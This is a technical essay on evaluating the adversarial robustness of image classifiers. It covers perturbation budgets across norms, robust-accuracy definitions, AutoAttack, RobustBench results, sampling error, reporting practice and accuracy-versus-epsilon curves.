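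None of these budgets contains another. The ℓ∞ budget allows perturbations whose ℓ2 norm is about 3.5 times the ℓ2 budget, while the ℓ2 budget allows a single value to change 16 times as much as the ℓ∞ budget does. A defence can therefore do well in one norm and badly in another.

The inequalities allow some safe conversions. A network that withstands every ℓ2 perturbation up to 1.74 also withstands every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 8/255, because the first set contains the second. In the other direction, robustness at 8/255 in ℓ∞ guarantees robustness only up to 0.031 in ℓ2, a sixteenth of the customary budget. To measure robustness between these limits, evaluators have to run an attack in the other norm.

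Another way to match budgets across norms is by how much they reduce accuracy. In *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2021) raised ε until an undefended CIFAR-10 network fell below 1% accuracy. This took 0.024 in ℓ∞, 0.78 in ℓ2 and 30.5 in ℓ1. The ℓ1 figure is about 1,270 times the ℓ∞ figure, although both reduce the network's accuracy by about the same amount.

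Budgets matched in this way also depend on how strong the attacks are. Xia and colleagues used ordinary PGD. Shirian and colleagues used APGD-L1, a version of PGD designed for ℓ1, and at a budget of only 4 it fooled an undefended network on 96.0% of the test images the network had originally classified correctly. The networks differ, and Xia and colleagues required a success rate above 96%, but the gap between 4 and their 30.5 still suggests that much of the larger budget is due to a weak ℓ1 attack.

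### How concentrated an ℓ1 attack has to be

ℓ1 attacks tend to make large changes to a few values, which can show up as bright specks. Shirian and colleagues tested whether the attacks need to do this. They kept the ℓ1 budget fixed and added a cap on how far any single value could move, from 64 levels down to 2. For each attack and network, they then looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's original success.

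All 18 combinations of attack, dataset and undefended network met this standard with a cap of 32 levels or less. On one CIFAR-10 network, a cap of 16 levels reduced APGD-L1's success only from 96.0% to 92.7%. Shirian and colleagues also compared capped and uncapped perturbations of nearly equal ℓ1 size, to check that the capped attacks weren't just making smaller changes overall. The median largest change was 16 levels with the cap and 78 without it.

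The attack has to apply the cap while it searches. When Shirian and colleagues ran the uncapped attack and cut off the large changes afterwards, its success rate was 46.7%, compared with 92.2% when they applied the cap at every step. Cutting changes off at the end leaves part of the budget unused, and an attack that applies the cap throughout can use that part on other values.

In another of their experiments, APGD-L1, with an ℓ1 budget of 4 and a cap of 8 levels, still fooled an undefended wide residual network on 93.0% of the images it had classified correctly. A perturbation within both limits has an ℓ2 length of at most √(4 × 8/255) = 0.35, so it fits within all three customary budgets (ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1). The choice among these budgets therefore hardly matters for an undefended network, because the small set of changes that all three allow is enough to defeat it.

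The choice matters much more for defended networks. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, none of the caps kept 95% of APGD-L1's success. This makes sense because the network had learned to resist small changes to many values, so large changes to a few values were a more promising attack.

Shirian and colleagues also used two learned measures of image similarity to assess how different the attacked ImageNet pictures looked. The capped perturbations scored as less visible on both, but the researchers note that this doesn't show that people would fail to notice them.

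### The effect of image size

An ImageNet classifier typically takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows the same change per value at any image size. The other norms add up changes across the whole image, so a fixed budget allows less change per value as the image grows.

To keep the change per value the same, an ℓ2 budget has to grow with the square root of the number of values, and an ℓ1 budget with the number itself. An ImageNet input has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 budget of 0.5 would be multiplied by 7 to give 3.5, and the ℓ1 budget of 12 would be multiplied by 49 to give 588.

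ImageNet's customary ℓ2 budget of 3.0 is therefore slightly stricter per value than CIFAR-10's 0.5, even though it is six times as large. Spread evenly, it changes each value by about 2.0 levels, compared with 2.3 on CIFAR-10. The difference is greater for Shirian and colleagues' main ℓ1 budgets of 4 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet, which come to 0.33 and 0.03 levels per value.

Two attacks that change each value by the same amount can still differ in strength and visibility. A larger image gives the attacker more values to change, and by Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, the small effects of those changes add up. The ℓ2 length of a full ℓ∞ perturbation, in which every value changes by epsilon, also grows with image size. It is 6.1 for an ImageNet picture at 4/255, compared with 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, even though each ImageNet value changes by only half as much.

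### The grey-image limit

No defence can work at every budget. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so each is at most 0.5 from the middle of the range. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can therefore turn every image into the same solid grey square. The classifier can give this square only one label, which is correct for one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so no defence can have a robust accuracy above 10% at this budget. If the attacker has to store pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255, the budget needed is 128/255, because no whole number is exactly halfway between 0 and 255.

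Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier defence paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. That paper tested only with FGSM, whose full-size step skips over the grey image, so its result showed only that FGSM had failed.

The same limit applies to training. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports an attempt to repeat Mądry and colleagues' MNIST training with ε from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. Training failed above 0.3. The paper attributes this to clearly visible distortion, but a network can still learn from visibly distorted images. For settings of 0.5 and above, the grey image is a better explanation, because no classifier could have succeeded.

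On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget stops being meaningful well below 0.5. Carlini and colleagues write that noise of 0.2, or 51 levels, makes most of the images completely unrecognisable. They give no data, so 0.2 is best read as an estimate, based on experience, of where the problem becomes severe. The customary budget of 8 levels is less than a sixth of that estimate.

### Distances between images of different classes

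Any budget rests on the assumption that a change within ε does not change the image's true class. Xia and colleagues say the ideal test would cover every image a person would see as the same or nearly the same. Nobody can specify that set, so evaluators use all images within ε instead. Xia and colleagues argue that this substitute is generally too small and so understates the risk. For example, raising every pixel value by 9 levels brightens a picture only slightly but exceeds the 8/255 limit. The substitute can also be too large if it includes images that no longer show the original class.

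Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in ℓ∞ distance. For every training and test image, they searched for the closest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances they found.

| Dataset | Customary ε in their comparison | Closest training pair | Closest test–training pair |
|---|---|---|---|
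| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The two closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes differ by 54 levels in at least one value, nearly seven times the customary budget. The measurements for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few duplicated or very noisy images.

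The relevant limit for a classifier is half this distance. Suppose a cat and a dog are 0.212 apart. The image halfway between them is 0.106 from each, so an attacker with that budget can turn either one into it. Whatever label the classifier gives that image will be wrong for the cat or the dog. Below 0.106, or 27 levels, no pair of training images makes such an error unavoidable.

Yang and colleagues proved that a perfect classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. It gives each image the label of the nearest class. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, the image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the label stays correct. They also let a CIFAR-10 network train on the test images, which they acknowledge is an unfair advantage, and it reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under attack at 0.031. This result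 shows that a network can represent such a classifier, but not that it can learn one from the training images alone.

These results are good evidence that overlapping classes don't explain the low robust accuracy of CIFAR-10 defences at 8/255, but weaker evidence that a change of 8 levels preserves an image's class. Yang and colleagues measured distances between photographs, but an attacked image is usually not a photograph from the dataset. An image 8 levels from a cat photograph could look like a dog to a person even if the nearest dog photograph were 54 levels away.

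An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can't turn any CIFAR-10 training image into a training image of another class, because the closest pair from different classes is 0.212 apart. But if Carlini and colleagues' estimate is right, most images are already unrecognisable at that budget. The distance between classes is the budget an attacker needs to reach a real image of something else, which may be much larger than the budget needed to make the original class unrecognisable.

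The choice of norm also affects the distances. In ℓ∞, two nearly identical photographs can be far apart if an edge has shifted by one pixel. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) also notes that an image can be far from both other classes and the rest of its own. Part of the large distance between classes may therefore reflect how far apart photographs generally are in ℓ∞, but that isn't the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues found smaller gaps between classes when they assigned labels at random.

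MNIST shows how much the choice of norm can affect what a budget allows. According to Carlini and colleagues, the median ℓ2 distance between a digit and the closest image of a different digit is less than 9. Changing every pixel by 0.3, the most an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 allows, gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 8.4. That is close to the median distance, but it can't turn one digit into the other because at least one pixel would have to change by 0.737. An ℓ2 budget of 8.4 would allow changes that large, and Mądry and colleagues thought that even an ℓ2 budget of 4.5 could confuse a person.

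### How recent papers choose a budget

Some researchers base ε on the distance between classes. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), which tests classifiers on random corruptions, sets ε to half the smallest distance. Using Yang and colleagues' figure, that would be 27 levels for CIFAR-10, more than three times the customary budget. The same rule can set a budget for every dataset, and a perfect score is possible in principle. The paper states that the value is unrelated to which changes people can see.

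In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a faster form of adversarial training on six datasets. They set ε to 8/255 for five of them, citing previous work. For TissueMNIST, a set of greyscale images of kidney cells, they lowered ε to 3/255 to keep the changes imperceptible and to avoid accidentally changing an image's true label.

This is a sensible adjustment, and it shows how much a budget depends on what the images contain. TissueMNIST and MNIST images are both greyscale and 28 × 28 pixels, but the customary MNIST budget is 25.5 times as large. A digit stays legible under heavy noise, but types of tissue can differ in fine texture that a much smaller change could hide.

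Teymourian and colleagues don't apply this reasoning to every dataset. They kept 8/255 for PathMNIST, a set of colour images of bowel tissue, even though they describe it as having finer textures and shorter distances between classes than CIFAR-10. They also used 8/255, twice the customary ImageNet budget, for a 100-class subset of ImageNet. On PathMNIST, their network's accuracy fell from 84.88% to 35.54% under AutoAttack. A pathologist would have to label the attacked images to determine how many of the new errors are the network's and how many come from changes that made the tissue look like a different type.

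## What a robust accuracy figure means and what must be reported with it

Most papers on CIFAR-10 defences sum up an attack test in one number, the robust accuracy. For N test images xᵢ with correct classes yᵢ, the robust accuracy of a classifier f at a budget ε is:

robust accuracy(ε) = (number of images for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every allowed δ) / N

An allowed perturbation δ has size at most ε and keeps xᵢ + δ within the image range. A perturbation of zero is allowed, so an image the classifier gets wrong without an attack also counts as wrong in robust accuracy, which therefore can never exceed clean accuracy.

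Nobody can check every allowed perturbation. With a budget of 8 levels, most of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values can take 17 whole levels, which gives up to 17^3,072 versions of the image, or about 10^3,780. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *RobustBench* (2021) that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

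An attack tries only a small number of the allowed perturbations. If one of them causes a misclassification, the image is not robust. If none does, the image counts as robust, although an untried perturbation may still cause one. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value. Adding a better attack can lower the figure but never raise it, because the earlier successes still count. The bound holds only if every perturbation stays within ε and the valid pixel range, since an attack that exceeds either limit can push the figure below the true value.

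Certified defences supply a lower bound on robust accuracy, which is occasionally close to the upper bound from attacks. One MNIST network has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3, and Croce and Hein measured 93.96% with AutoAttack, so the true figure lies within a 0.64-point range. For most CIFAR-10 defences, only the upper bound is informative, because the proven accuracy is usually far below the accuracy measured under attack.

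### Which images count

Robust accuracy is measured over all test images, while attack success rate is usually measured over only those the network classifies correctly without an attack, so the two usually don't add up to 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network classifies 9,368 of the 10,000 test images correctly without an attack and 7,371 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Its robust accuracy is therefore 73.7%, and the attack success rate is 21.3% (1,997 of 9,368).

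| Quantity | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 7,371 of 10,000 | 73.7% |
| All errors under attack | 2,629 of 10,000 | 26.3% |
| Attack success rate on correctly classified images | 1,997 of 9,368 | 21.3% |
| Correctly classified images that survive | 7,371 of 9,368 | 78.7% |

A paper that tests only correctly classified images and reports the share that stay correct under attack as "robust accuracy" would give 78.7% for this network, which is five points too high. Readers can correct the figure by multiplying it by the clean accuracy (0.787 × 93.68% = 73.7%), but only if the paper reports the clean accuracy.

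The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. In Croce and Hein's tests, Mądry and colleagues' public network had 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy, while a 2020 defence by Pang and colleagues had 80.89% and 43.48%. Mądry and colleagues' network is slightly ahead when all images are counted. But of the images each network classified correctly before the attack, Mądry and colleagues' still classifies 50.5% correctly under attack, compared with 53.8% for Pang and colleagues'. The second measure favours Pang and colleagues' network because it excludes images misclassified before the attack, and that network has more of them.

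Papers also disagree on what counts as a successful attack. Carlini and colleagues note that most papers require the original image to be classified correctly, but some accept any change in the predicted class. Under the looser rule, an attack succeeds even if it changes a wrong prediction to the correct one.

### The worst case for each image

An attacker can run several attacks on an image and use whichever one works. If attack A fools a classifier on two images out of five and attack B fools it on two others, the attacker can fool it on four of the five.

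| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | 60% |
| Attack B | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | 60% |
| Either attack | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | 20% |

To compute robust accuracy against several attacks, the evaluator has to take the worst result for each image and then average over the images. Suppose two attacks each leave a model with 60% accuracy, but the model misclassifies different images under each attack. Its robust accuracy is then at most 20%, whereas averaging the two accuracies or reporting only the stronger attack would give 60%.

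The effect is usually much smaller than in this example, because attacks tend to succeed on the same images. Carlini and colleagues say that the single strongest attack often comes very close to the worst case per image. In Croce and Hein's tests, the best CIFAR-10 defence had an accuracy of 59.54% under the strongest of four attacks and 59.53% under all four together, a difference of one image. But the gap was larger for a defence by Wang and Zhang, whose accuracy was 29.10% under the strongest attack and 26.93% under all four.

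Some recent papers report this figure alongside the separate attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* gives an "ensemble" accuracy that counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly without an attack and under FGSM, 20-step PGD, 100-step PGD and a 30-step Carlini–Wagner attack. It uses a step size of a tenth of ε. For one rival defence in its comparison, accuracy was 51.07% under 100-step PGD, the strongest of these attacks, 49.73% under the ensemble and 48.10% under AutoAttack. Two of the four attacks differ only in their number of steps, so the ensemble is less varied than its size suggests.

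### The DeepSec comparison

In 2019 Ling and colleagues presented DeepSec, a platform for comparing many attacks and defences on equal terms. Carlini (2019) argued in a short reply, *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, that DeepSec's main results were invalid. Several of his objections concern how the platform combined attack results into a single figure.

DeepSec averaged its results over attacks and even over norms. Carlini explained that its figure of 60% robustness for a defence would mean that an attacker fails 60% of the time when picking a norm at random (ℓ∞ 50% of the time, ℓ2 45% and ℓ0 5%) and then picking one of the attacks for that norm at random. No real attacker would do this. On CIFAR-10, the average ranked a simple form of adversarial training above all the other defences, although stronger attacks had already shown it to be weaker than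 Mądry and colleagues' method in every norm.

DeepSec also used the wrong attacks. It made its adversarial images on an undefended network and reused them on each defended network, while describing the test as white-box. Images made this way had barely lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network, so they are a poor test of a defence's strength.

This design also distorted the comparison between attacks, because DeepSec replayed only the images that had fooled the undefended network. Against one defence, a single-step attack succeeded on 39% of 134 images (about 52), while its stronger, iterative version succeeded on 16.3% of 1,000 images (163).

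Some of the budgets were far too large. DeepSec tested ℓ∞ limits of up to 0.6 on the 0–1 range, but 0.5 is already enough for an attacker to turn any image solid grey. At 0.6, the attacker can set every pixel value to any level between 0.4 and 0.6, and so can replace a frog with a low-contrast truck. Yet DeepSec's MNIST attacks succeeded less often at 0.6 than at 0.2 or below, which can't be right, since the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller ones allow.

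Carlini found errors in the code as well. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, DeepSec reported a 30.4% success rate for FGSM, while his own implementation reached 66% on the same network. He also ran DeepSec's FGSM code 16 times and got a mean of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so many of the differences in DeepSec's tables could be due to chance. He conceded that the results might show something about how attacks transfer between networks, but not how well the defences work.

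Some evaluations still average over attacks. Talluri's 2026 framework reports worst cases across norms, but its overall "security score" is the sum of 0.4 times the clean accuracy, 0.4 times one minus the mean attack success rate, and 0.2 times the certified share. Suppose two networks, neither with any certified share, are tested against the same four attacks. The first has 95% clean accuracy. Three of the attacks never succeed against it and the fourth always does, so its mean attack success rate is 25% and its score is 0.68. The second has 85% clean accuracy, and all four attacks succeed on the same 40% of its correctly classified images, so its score is 0.58. The first network scores higher even though its robust accuracy is zero and the second's is 51%.

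### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that evaluators wouldn't have to tune an attack for each defence. It runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the previous attacks. If the classifier always makes the same prediction for the same image, this gives the same worst case per image as running every attack on every image, with less computation.

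1. **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps increased the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and returns to the best image found so far. It uses the cross-entropy loss and runs for 100 steps.
2. **Targeted APGD-DLR** uses the same search with a different loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them.
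3. **Targeted FAB** is a minimum-norm attack, which also aims at nine classes. It succeeds if the smallest perturbation it finds is within ε.
4. **Square Attack** is a black-box attack. It makes random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries to the network. It uses no gradients.

The second loss corrects a weakness of cross-entropy. A network's probabilities come from a raw score, or logit, for each class. If the correct class's score is far above the others, its probability rounds to exactly 1, the gradient rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. A defender can cause this just by multiplying all the scores by a large constant, which doesn't change a single prediction. The difference of logits ratio, or DLR, avoids the problem by dividing one gap between scores by another. For a correctly classified image, the untargeted form is:

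DLR = −(highest score − second highest) / (highest score − third highest)

If the three highest scores are 10, 8 and 4, the DLR loss is −2/6, or −0.33. Multiplying every score by 100 gives −200/600, which is the same value. The targeted form replaces the second-highest score with the target class's score and adjusts the denominator to match.

An image that survives the three white-box attacks has gone through 1,900 steps (100 for the first attack and 900 for each of the other two) before the 5,000 queries begin. Croce and Hein chose such different attacks because each can fail badly on some defence. The table shows the robust accuracy that each attack left on three of the CIFAR-10 defences they tested. They tested the last defence at an epsilon of 0.031 and the others at 8/255.

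| Defence | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

On the first network, the white-box attacks give accuracies within half a percentage point of each other. On the second, an evaluator using only APGD-CE would have roughly confirmed the original 66.9%. On the third, FAB left accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%, while the only attack that uses no gradients lowered it most, which is a sign of gradient masking.

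In 2020, Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic defences with AutoAttack and, for all but one, found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 defences and more than 30 for eight. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 defences tested at 8/255, the two with the highest reported figures, 68.7% and 66.9%, ranked 17th and 22nd under AutoAttack. Some of the original papers had used only part of the test set, but sampling error cannot plausibly explain gaps of 30 points.

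AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. It left one defence at 52.84%, although the defence's own evaluation had already reached 52.81% using PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. Carlini and colleagues had argued in 2019 that running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, and that an evaluation also needs adaptive attacks designed for the specific defence.

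### RobustBench and the current record

The RobustBench leaderboard applies AutoAttack to defences that meet three conditions. The network's gradients must not be zero for almost all inputs, it must always give the same output for the same image, and it must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image. Croce and colleagues exclude other defences because standard attacks often fail on them, and this failure does not show that they are robust. They accept that the conditions may bias the leaderboard against some kinds of defence, and say they will relax them if someone develops a reliable standard test.

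The maintainers run their own evaluation of each defence. They keep separate CIFAR-10 lists for the customary ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets, so each ranking holds at one budget only. Each entry shows the clean accuracy, the accuracy under AutoAttack and the "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest that any valid attack has produced. Another column marks AutoAttack results that may be unreliable, for example because Square Attack found many adversarial images that the white-box attacks had missed. This happened with Xiao and colleagues' defence. When Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack on it with 30 restarts instead of one, its robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. Xiao and colleagues had reported 52.4%.

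Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 network ranks first at 8/255, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed it as number one in June 2026. In July, *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 models in the same list, none published after 2024. The record has therefore stood for about two years, partly because the list includes no newer defences.

The second entry on RobustBench has a higher AutoAttack score than the first. MeanSparse takes Bartoldson and colleagues' network and adds an operation that removes small variations in its internal values, which raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%. When evaluators ran both versions of APGD with a smooth substitute for that operation in the gradient computation, accuracy fell to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists MeanSparse at 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the adapted attack, just below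 the 42.66% of the network it was built on.

These results remove the evidence that MeanSparse makes a network stronger. They don't prove that it makes a network weaker, because the two final figures come from different attacks and both are upper bounds. When a defence adds a component to an existing network and gains a point or two under AutoAttack, the gain may come from the component's effect on the attack.

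### Sampling error

A robust accuracy also depends on which images the evaluator tested. If the figure is p and the number of images is n, an approximate 95% interval for the accuracy on further images of the same kind is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At p = 70%, the intervals are:

| Images tested | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±2.8 points |
| 2,500 | ±1.8 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 points |

If a model's measured robust accuracy is 70% on 1,000 images, its true robust accuracy could plausibly be 68% or 72%. Testing ten times as many images narrows the confidence interval only by a factor of about three.

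Comparisons between two defences can be more precise if both are tested on the same images, because difficult images tend to be difficult for both. The precision then depends on how often the two results differ. Suppose that, under attack, defence A correctly classifies 300 of the 10,000 test images that B gets wrong, and B correctly classifies 200 that A gets wrong. A leads by 1.0 point, with an interval of about ±0.4. Treating the two figures as separate samples would give an interval of about ±1.3, which includes zero and so would hide the difference. Readers can make this calculation only if the results for each image are published.

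Testing more images narrows the confidence interval but does not correct for a weak attack. Wang and Zhang's 66.9% was 40 points above what AutoAttack found, and testing a million images with the same attack would only have estimated the same inflated figure more precisely. The interval applies to accuracy under one particular attack, which is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The true value may be well below the interval.

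### A test on a quarter of the images

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* shows how these problems combine. Its defence replaces the last layer of an existing robust network with a classifier that compares the image's internal features with a typical set for each class. To save computation, the paper tests 2,500 of the 10,000 images, runs APGD for 40 steps instead of 100 and leaves out FAB. It retests the original networks with the same reduced settings.

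| Original network | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui | 67.7% | 69.8% | 92.9% | 91.8% |
| Wang | 71.3% | 72.9% | 93.4% | 92.0% |
| Jia | 58.0% | 63.6% | 85.3% | 82.8% |
| Bartoldson | 74.1% | 76.4% | 93.7% | 91.9% |

The paper says that its figures run about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's and attributes this to the shorter attacks. Sampling could also explain a gap of that size, because at 74% accuracy a random quarter of the test set can easily differ from the whole set by 1.5 points in either direction. The 76.4% therefore shouldn't be ranked against the official 73.71%, and the paper rightly compares it with its own 74.1%.

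Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gains. Both versions of each network were tested on the same images, so a gain of 2.3 points could be chance only if the two versions gave different results on about 860 of the 2,500 images. That would be a lot of disagreement for two classifiers that share all their earlier layers.

The strength of the attack is a more serious concern. The new classifier can switch abruptly between answers, which makes its gradients unreliable. The paper therefore runs APGD on two substitutes, the original last layer and a smoothed version of the new one, and then runs Square Attack on the real defence. This is much better than running PGD on the new classifier and trusting the result. However, the attack on the original network can use its own gradients, while the attack on the new one has to rely on substitutes. If the substitutes are even slightly imperfect, the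 upper bound for the new network will be looser than the one for the original, and the defence will appear to gain accuracy. In a similar case, MeanSparse gained 1.6 points under AutoAttack, but the gain disappeared under a better attack.

The new classifier also builds some of its class comparisons from the batch of images it is processing, so its prediction for one image can depend on the others in the batch. The definition of robust accuracy assumes a single prediction for each image, so for a defence like this the evaluator should state the batch size and how the batches were put together.

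The figures show only that, on the same short test, the modified networks resisted these attacks more often than the originals, while their clean accuracy was 1.1 to 2.5 points lower. Claiming a new record would require the full test set, standard AutoAttack and an independent attempt to design a stronger attack.

Reduced tests are more suitable where only the trend matters. Bartoldson and colleagues used 40-step PGD across hundreds of training runs to study how robust accuracy changes with network size and training data. They note that this attack gives figures about one point higher than AutoAttack does, but an error that is roughly the same for every network has little effect on a trend. They used AutoAttack for the networks they presented as records.

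### What to report

Carlini and colleagues ask authors to list every attack with its settings, especially the number of steps. They prefer a short table of different, carefully adapted attacks to a long table of similar ones. When a paper compares its defence with older ones, it should use the lowest valid figure for each. If a defence was published with 99% accuracy and a later attack reduced that to 80%, the comparison should use 80%.

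Extra training data should be reported separately, because it raises both clean and robust accuracy and can make a training method look better than it is. RobustBench has a column for extra data, but the column doesn't mark Bartoldson and colleagues' network, whose 300 million synthetic images appear only in a note. Synthetic images clearly matter, since another of their networks reached 71.7% under AutoAttack after training only on such images.

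Authors should also say how they chose the checkpoint, the saved version of the network that they tested. Training produces many checkpoints, and picking the one with the highest robust accuracy on the test set favours those that scored well by chance. If ten checkpoints each had a true accuracy of 70% and independent sampling errors, the best of the ten would score about 0.7 points too high on 10,000 images and 2.2 points too high on 1,000. Checkpoints from one training run make many of the same errors, so the real bias is smaller, but authors can avoid it by choosing the checkpoint on images held back from the training set.

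A complete statement fits into one long sentence. For an imaginary network, it might read:

> On all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the network has 88.4% clean accuracy and at most 58.9% robust accuracy in ℓ∞ at ε = 8/255, with pixels on the 0–1 range. For robust accuracy, an image counts as wrong if the network misclassifies it without an attack, under PGD, or under any of the four attacks in standard AutoAttack. PGD used 100 steps of 2/255 and ten random restarts. AutoAttack used 100 steps per white-box run with its automatic step sizes, 5,000 queries for Square Attack, and no extra restarts. The network was trained on 49,000 CIFAR-10 images and one million synthetic images from a generator trained on the same 49,000. The checkpoint was chosen for its accuracy under 20-step PGD on the remaining 1,000 training images.

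## The accuracy-versus-epsilon curve and how it compares defences

A robust accuracy at 8/255 is one point on a curve. The whole curve comes from one property of each test image, the size of the smallest allowed perturbation that makes the classifier get it wrong. Call that size d(x), and let it be zero for an image the classifier gets wrong without an attack. For N test images:

robust accuracy(ε) = (number of images with d(x) > ε) / N

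The curve starts at the clean accuracy and never rises, because a perturbation that fits within one budget also fits within every larger one.

Suppose an evaluator knows the smallest distances for ten images on each of two models, in levels of the 0–255 range:

- Model A: 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 9, 10, 12, 14, 20
- Model B: 0, 0, 5, 6, 7, 7, 9, 9, 10, 11

Counting the distances above each budget gives both curves.

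| ε in levels | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Model B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Model A leads by 10 points without an attack, model B leads by 20 points at an epsilon of 4 levels, and A leads again by 10 points at 8 levels. A benchmark could rank either model first, depending on its reference epsilon. The lead changes because A loses three of its nine correct images within 3 levels but keeps five of them until at least 9, while all eight of B's correct images fail between 5 and 11 levels.

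### Two ways to draw the curve

A fixed-budget attack such as PGD tests the classifier at only one ε, so the evaluator has to run it at many budgets to plot the curve. The simplest choice is a grid such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 levels. If an attack gets an image misclassified at 4 levels, the evaluator doesn't need to attack that image again at 8, because the same perturbation is within the larger budget. Reusing successful perturbations saves computation and ensures that measured accuracy never rises as ε increases.

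Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search on each image as a faster alternative. Suppose PGD fools the classifier on a frog at 16 levels. The evaluator next tries 8 levels, where the attack fails, then 12, where it succeeds, 10, where it fails, and 11, where it succeeds. These five runs place the distance between 10 and 11 levels. However, if the attack fails even once through bad luck, the search moves to larger budgets and records a distance that is too large.

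A minimum-norm attack searches directly for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty that applies while the classifier is still correct. A constant c weights the penalty, and the attack searches for the value of c that gives the smallest successful perturbation.

FMN, short for fast minimum-norm, works more like PGD with a moving limit. It shrinks the limit towards the smallest successful perturbation so far when the current image fools the classifier, and expands it otherwise. The attack therefore moves back and forth across the boundary between classes while it reduces the size of the perturbation. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) introduced FMN for the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms and reported that it ran up to three times faster per query than competing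 attacks. *HO-FMN* (2024) added an automatic search over the attack's settings and used it to trace complete curves for 12 robust models.

One run of a minimum-norm attack gives one distance per image. The evaluator sorts the distances and can then read off the accuracy at any ε. If 2,600 of 10,000 distances are at most 8/255, for example, robust accuracy at 8/255 is 74%.

With either method, the measured curve is an upper bound on the true curve, just as robust accuracy measured at a single epsilon is an upper bound on the true value. If the evaluator runs several attacks, the right distance for each image is the shortest that any of them found.

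### The area under the curve

Each image contributes a strip to the area under the curve, 1/N high and d(x) long. The whole area is therefore the mean distance:

area = (d(x₁) + d(x₂) + … + d(x_N)) / N

Model A's distances add up to 76 and model B's to 64, so the areas are 7.6 and 6.4 levels. For attacks with no budget, Carlini and colleagues recommend the mean or the median distance as the most useful single number. The two can rank models differently. Both models here have a median of 7 levels, but A does better on the mean.

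The area also depends on where the evaluator stops measuring. Up to 8 levels, model A's area is 5.1 and model B's is 5.7, which reverses the order. B stays ahead until the upper limit passes about 11.3 levels. The lower limit matters too. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) divides the area by the width of the range, which gives the average accuracy between two stated budgets:

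average accuracy = (area from ε_min to ε_max) / (ε_max − ε_min)

That paper tests budgets from 0.05 to 0.35, or about 13 to 89 levels. Over that range, model B would score zero and model A about 1%, although both resist smaller perturbations fairly well. The area under the curve is therefore hard to interpret without the range of ε it covers.

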